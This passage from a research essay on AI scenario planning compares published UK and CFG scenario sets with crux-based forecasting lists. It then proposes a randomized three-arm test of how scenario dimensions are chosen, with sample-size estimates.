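| **Safety** | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| **Capability** | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| **Use** | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| **Cooperation** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Access and safety effectively form a single dimension in this set. Both scenarios with open access are unsafe, and all three with controlled access are fairly safe. An official deciding whether to restrict open models would find no scenario in which they are safe, or in which controlled models are dangerous. Cooperation never scores above 3, so the set also can't show how a policy would fare if countries worked closely together.

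GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the set and fixes some of this. One new scenario, "Augmented Growth", has relatively strong international cooperation, and "Take-Off" combines concentrated access with dangerous systems. But the scenario with the most open access still has weak security.

After peer review, the team also separated job losses from AI adoption, which gave the new set six dimensions. "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" have similar AI capabilities, but most people keep their place in the work process in the first, while many lose their jobs in the second. Karger and colleagues' results support using this kind of contrast. GO-Science acknowledges that the set generally assumes that higher capability leads to more adoption, though capability could rise without adoption following.

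The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built its set of scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. Its team discussed 25 factors and kept nine that seemed relevant to decisions and reasonably independent of one another. The nine factors form 512 combinations if each is treated as a yes/no question. The team discarded the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types of future.

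One of CFG's rules excludes every combination in which powerful models are freely available but nobody misuses them on a large scale. CFG explains that it chose this rule because misuse is more relevant to policy, not because the excluded futures are unlikely. This rule alone excludes a quarter of the 512 combinations. It also creates the same gap as in the British sets, even though a future with harmless open models is highly relevant to anyone considering a ban on them.

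The fourth set consists of Karger and colleagues' three levels of progress. The researchers chose its single dimension themselves to separate the pace of AI progress from its economic effects. The dimension is easy to understand and well suited to surveys. But it combines research, creativity, robotics and other abilities, so respondents who expected uneven progress had to pick the best overall match.

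The next table compares the other three sets with the long-term disagreements that Rosenberg and colleagues identified, which come closest to a crux-derived list.

| Uncertainty | UK, 2023 | UK, 2026 | CFG, 2025 | Long-term cruxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pace of AI capability** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Safety or alignment** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Who controls or can use AI** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
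| **International cooperation or rivalry** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Adoption** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Job losses** | Within use | Yes | No | No |
| **How well society responds to AI dangers** | No | No | Partly, through a treaty | Yes |
| **Whether killing everyone stays difficult** | No | No | No | Yes |

All four columns include capability and safety, so a team would probably choose these two whichever method it used. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second British set took most of its dimensions from the first, and CFG's team knew the first set and took part in a network where researchers criticised one another's scenarios.

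The differences are more informative. CFG excluded job losses because it thought they would mainly follow from how autonomous AI becomes, while the British team made them a separate dimension. The economists' forecasts support the British choice. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement among economists about the same scenario explained 40% of the variance, while the difference between scenarios explained less than 4%. Job losses therefore depend on much more than capability. CFG's choice may still be reasonable for a set mainly about security.

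The cruxes add society's response and the difficulty of killing everyone, but leave out access, cooperation and adoption. These differences reflect the ultimate question at least as much as the method. If the participants had discussed employment in 2040, adoption would probably have been on their list.

Hardly anyone has evaluated these sets. For the first British set, a research company asked members of the public how plausible the scenarios were and what worried them. GO-Science says the exercise was smaller and quicker than it would have liked, and the findings were mostly about attitudes to AI, such as the priority people gave to safety. Government departments have used the set to test policies and regularly ask for it, but this doesn't show that their policies improved. Experts commented on the later British set and on CFG's before publication. None of these teams compared people who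 used its set with people who used another set or no set.

### A test with three arms

A direct test should separate the choice of dimensions from everything else. It could start from one list of 24 uncertainties, drawn from the published sets and the crux studies, and use them to help officials decide on the AI licensing law. The test would have six steps:

1. The researchers form groups of six, each with three people who are concerned about AI risk and three sceptics, and randomly assign the groups to three arms. Every group gets the same briefing and the same three hours.
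2. Workshop groups discuss the list and vote for two dimensions. In crux groups, members forecast how each uncertainty would affect the ultimate question, then make joint forecasts for the best four, and the researchers select the most informative pair. Random groups discuss the list for the same time, and then a program draws two dimensions.
3. Writers who don't know which arm a pair came from turn it into four stories. Each writer works equally often for all three arms.
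4. Groups choose between policy options and give their reasons, both before and after reading the stories.
5. Independent raters score the consistency and diversity of the stories without knowing the arm.
6. Other raters score the groups' decisions and reasons, without knowing the arm or which answer came first.

Using the same mix of people in every arm keeps differences between panels from being mistaken for differences between methods. The stories also need the same level of detail. At the pilot workshop on the governance of complex AI systems described in *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026), the organisers left some details of a scenario open. Groups sometimes spent time debating what to focus on, but these discussions also produced the most novel insights. A method could therefore seem more creative because its stories were vaguer.

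The choice of ultimate question could decide the result in advance. If the crux groups forecast extinction while the decision is about licensing, their dimensions may be irrelevant to it. A fairer question would be whether the government will regret the law by 2035. The groups should also make a second decision that the dimensions weren't chosen for, such as whether to fund retraining for displaced workers. This would show whether crux-derived dimensions are useful only for the question that produced them.

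Half of the groups in each arm could read their own scenarios, and the other half could read those of another group in the same arm. If workshop dimensions did better only among groups that had chosen them, ownership would probably be the reason. But detecting such a difference would require about four times as many groups as detecting an equally large difference between two arms, so this part of the test could only be exploratory.

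A common list removes what may be the main benefit of expert interviews: finding uncertainties that a workshop would never have listed. To measure this benefit, a second test would have to let each method produce its own list.

### How many people it would take

The group has to be the unit of analysis, because six people who have talked for three hours no longer give independent answers. If the correlation between answers within a group is 0.3, the 384 people in 64 groups provide only as much information as about 154 independent people.

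The table shows how many groups the test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two arms, at the usual 5% threshold. The last two rows use a stricter threshold to account for comparing all three arms with one another.

| Difference to detect | Groups per arm | People in two arms | People in three arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***d* = 0.5** | 64 | 768 | 1,152 |
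| ***d* = 0.8** | 26 | 312 | 468 |
| ***d* = 0.5, all comparisons** | 86 | – | 1,548 |
| ***d* = 0.8, all comparisons** | 35 | – | 630 |

The researchers could avoid the stricter threshold by specifying in advance that the comparison between cruxes and workshops is the main one. They would still need 768 stories for 64 groups in each of three arms. Language models could draft the stories from identical instructions, and human editors could check the drafts.

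Finding the experts would be harder. In FRI's 2026 survey, 264 experts and superforecasters had completed both the first and the eighth round. If all of them gave up a day, they would fill 44 groups of six, enough to detect a difference between two arms only if it were about 0.9 standard deviations or more. A larger test would have to rely mostly on officials and graduate students, who may know too little to make good conditional forecasts. Small groups would also put the crux method at a disadvantage, because six people's scores are noisy. If the crux arm did badly, the researchers should select its cruxes again using pooled forecasts from many groups before blaming the method.

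With 64 groups per arm, even an estimated difference of exactly zero would be compatible with a true difference of up to about a third of a standard deviation in either direction. But if neither arm did clearly better than random choice, teams would have good reason to spend less time choosing dimensions and more on the list or the stories.

The number of groups the test needs may depend most on how often the two methods choose the same pair of dimensions. Suppose crux-derived dimensions have an advantage of 0.8 standard deviations when the pairs differ, but the methods choose the same pair 40% of the time. The average advantage then falls to about 0.48 standard deviations, and the test needs about 70 groups per arm instead of 26. Such overlap seems likely, because capability and safety appear in all the published sets.

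Researchers could first measure how much the two arms' choices overlap, at a fraction of the full test's cost, by having twenty groups per arm choose dimensions from the common list without writing stories. Before that, a panel of simulated experts like the one Ross and Ross used could help find unclear instructions and badly worded uncertainties, though it couldn't replace the human groups. If the human groups in both arms mostly chose the same pairs, the full test would hardly be worth running, and teams could use whichever method was cheaper.
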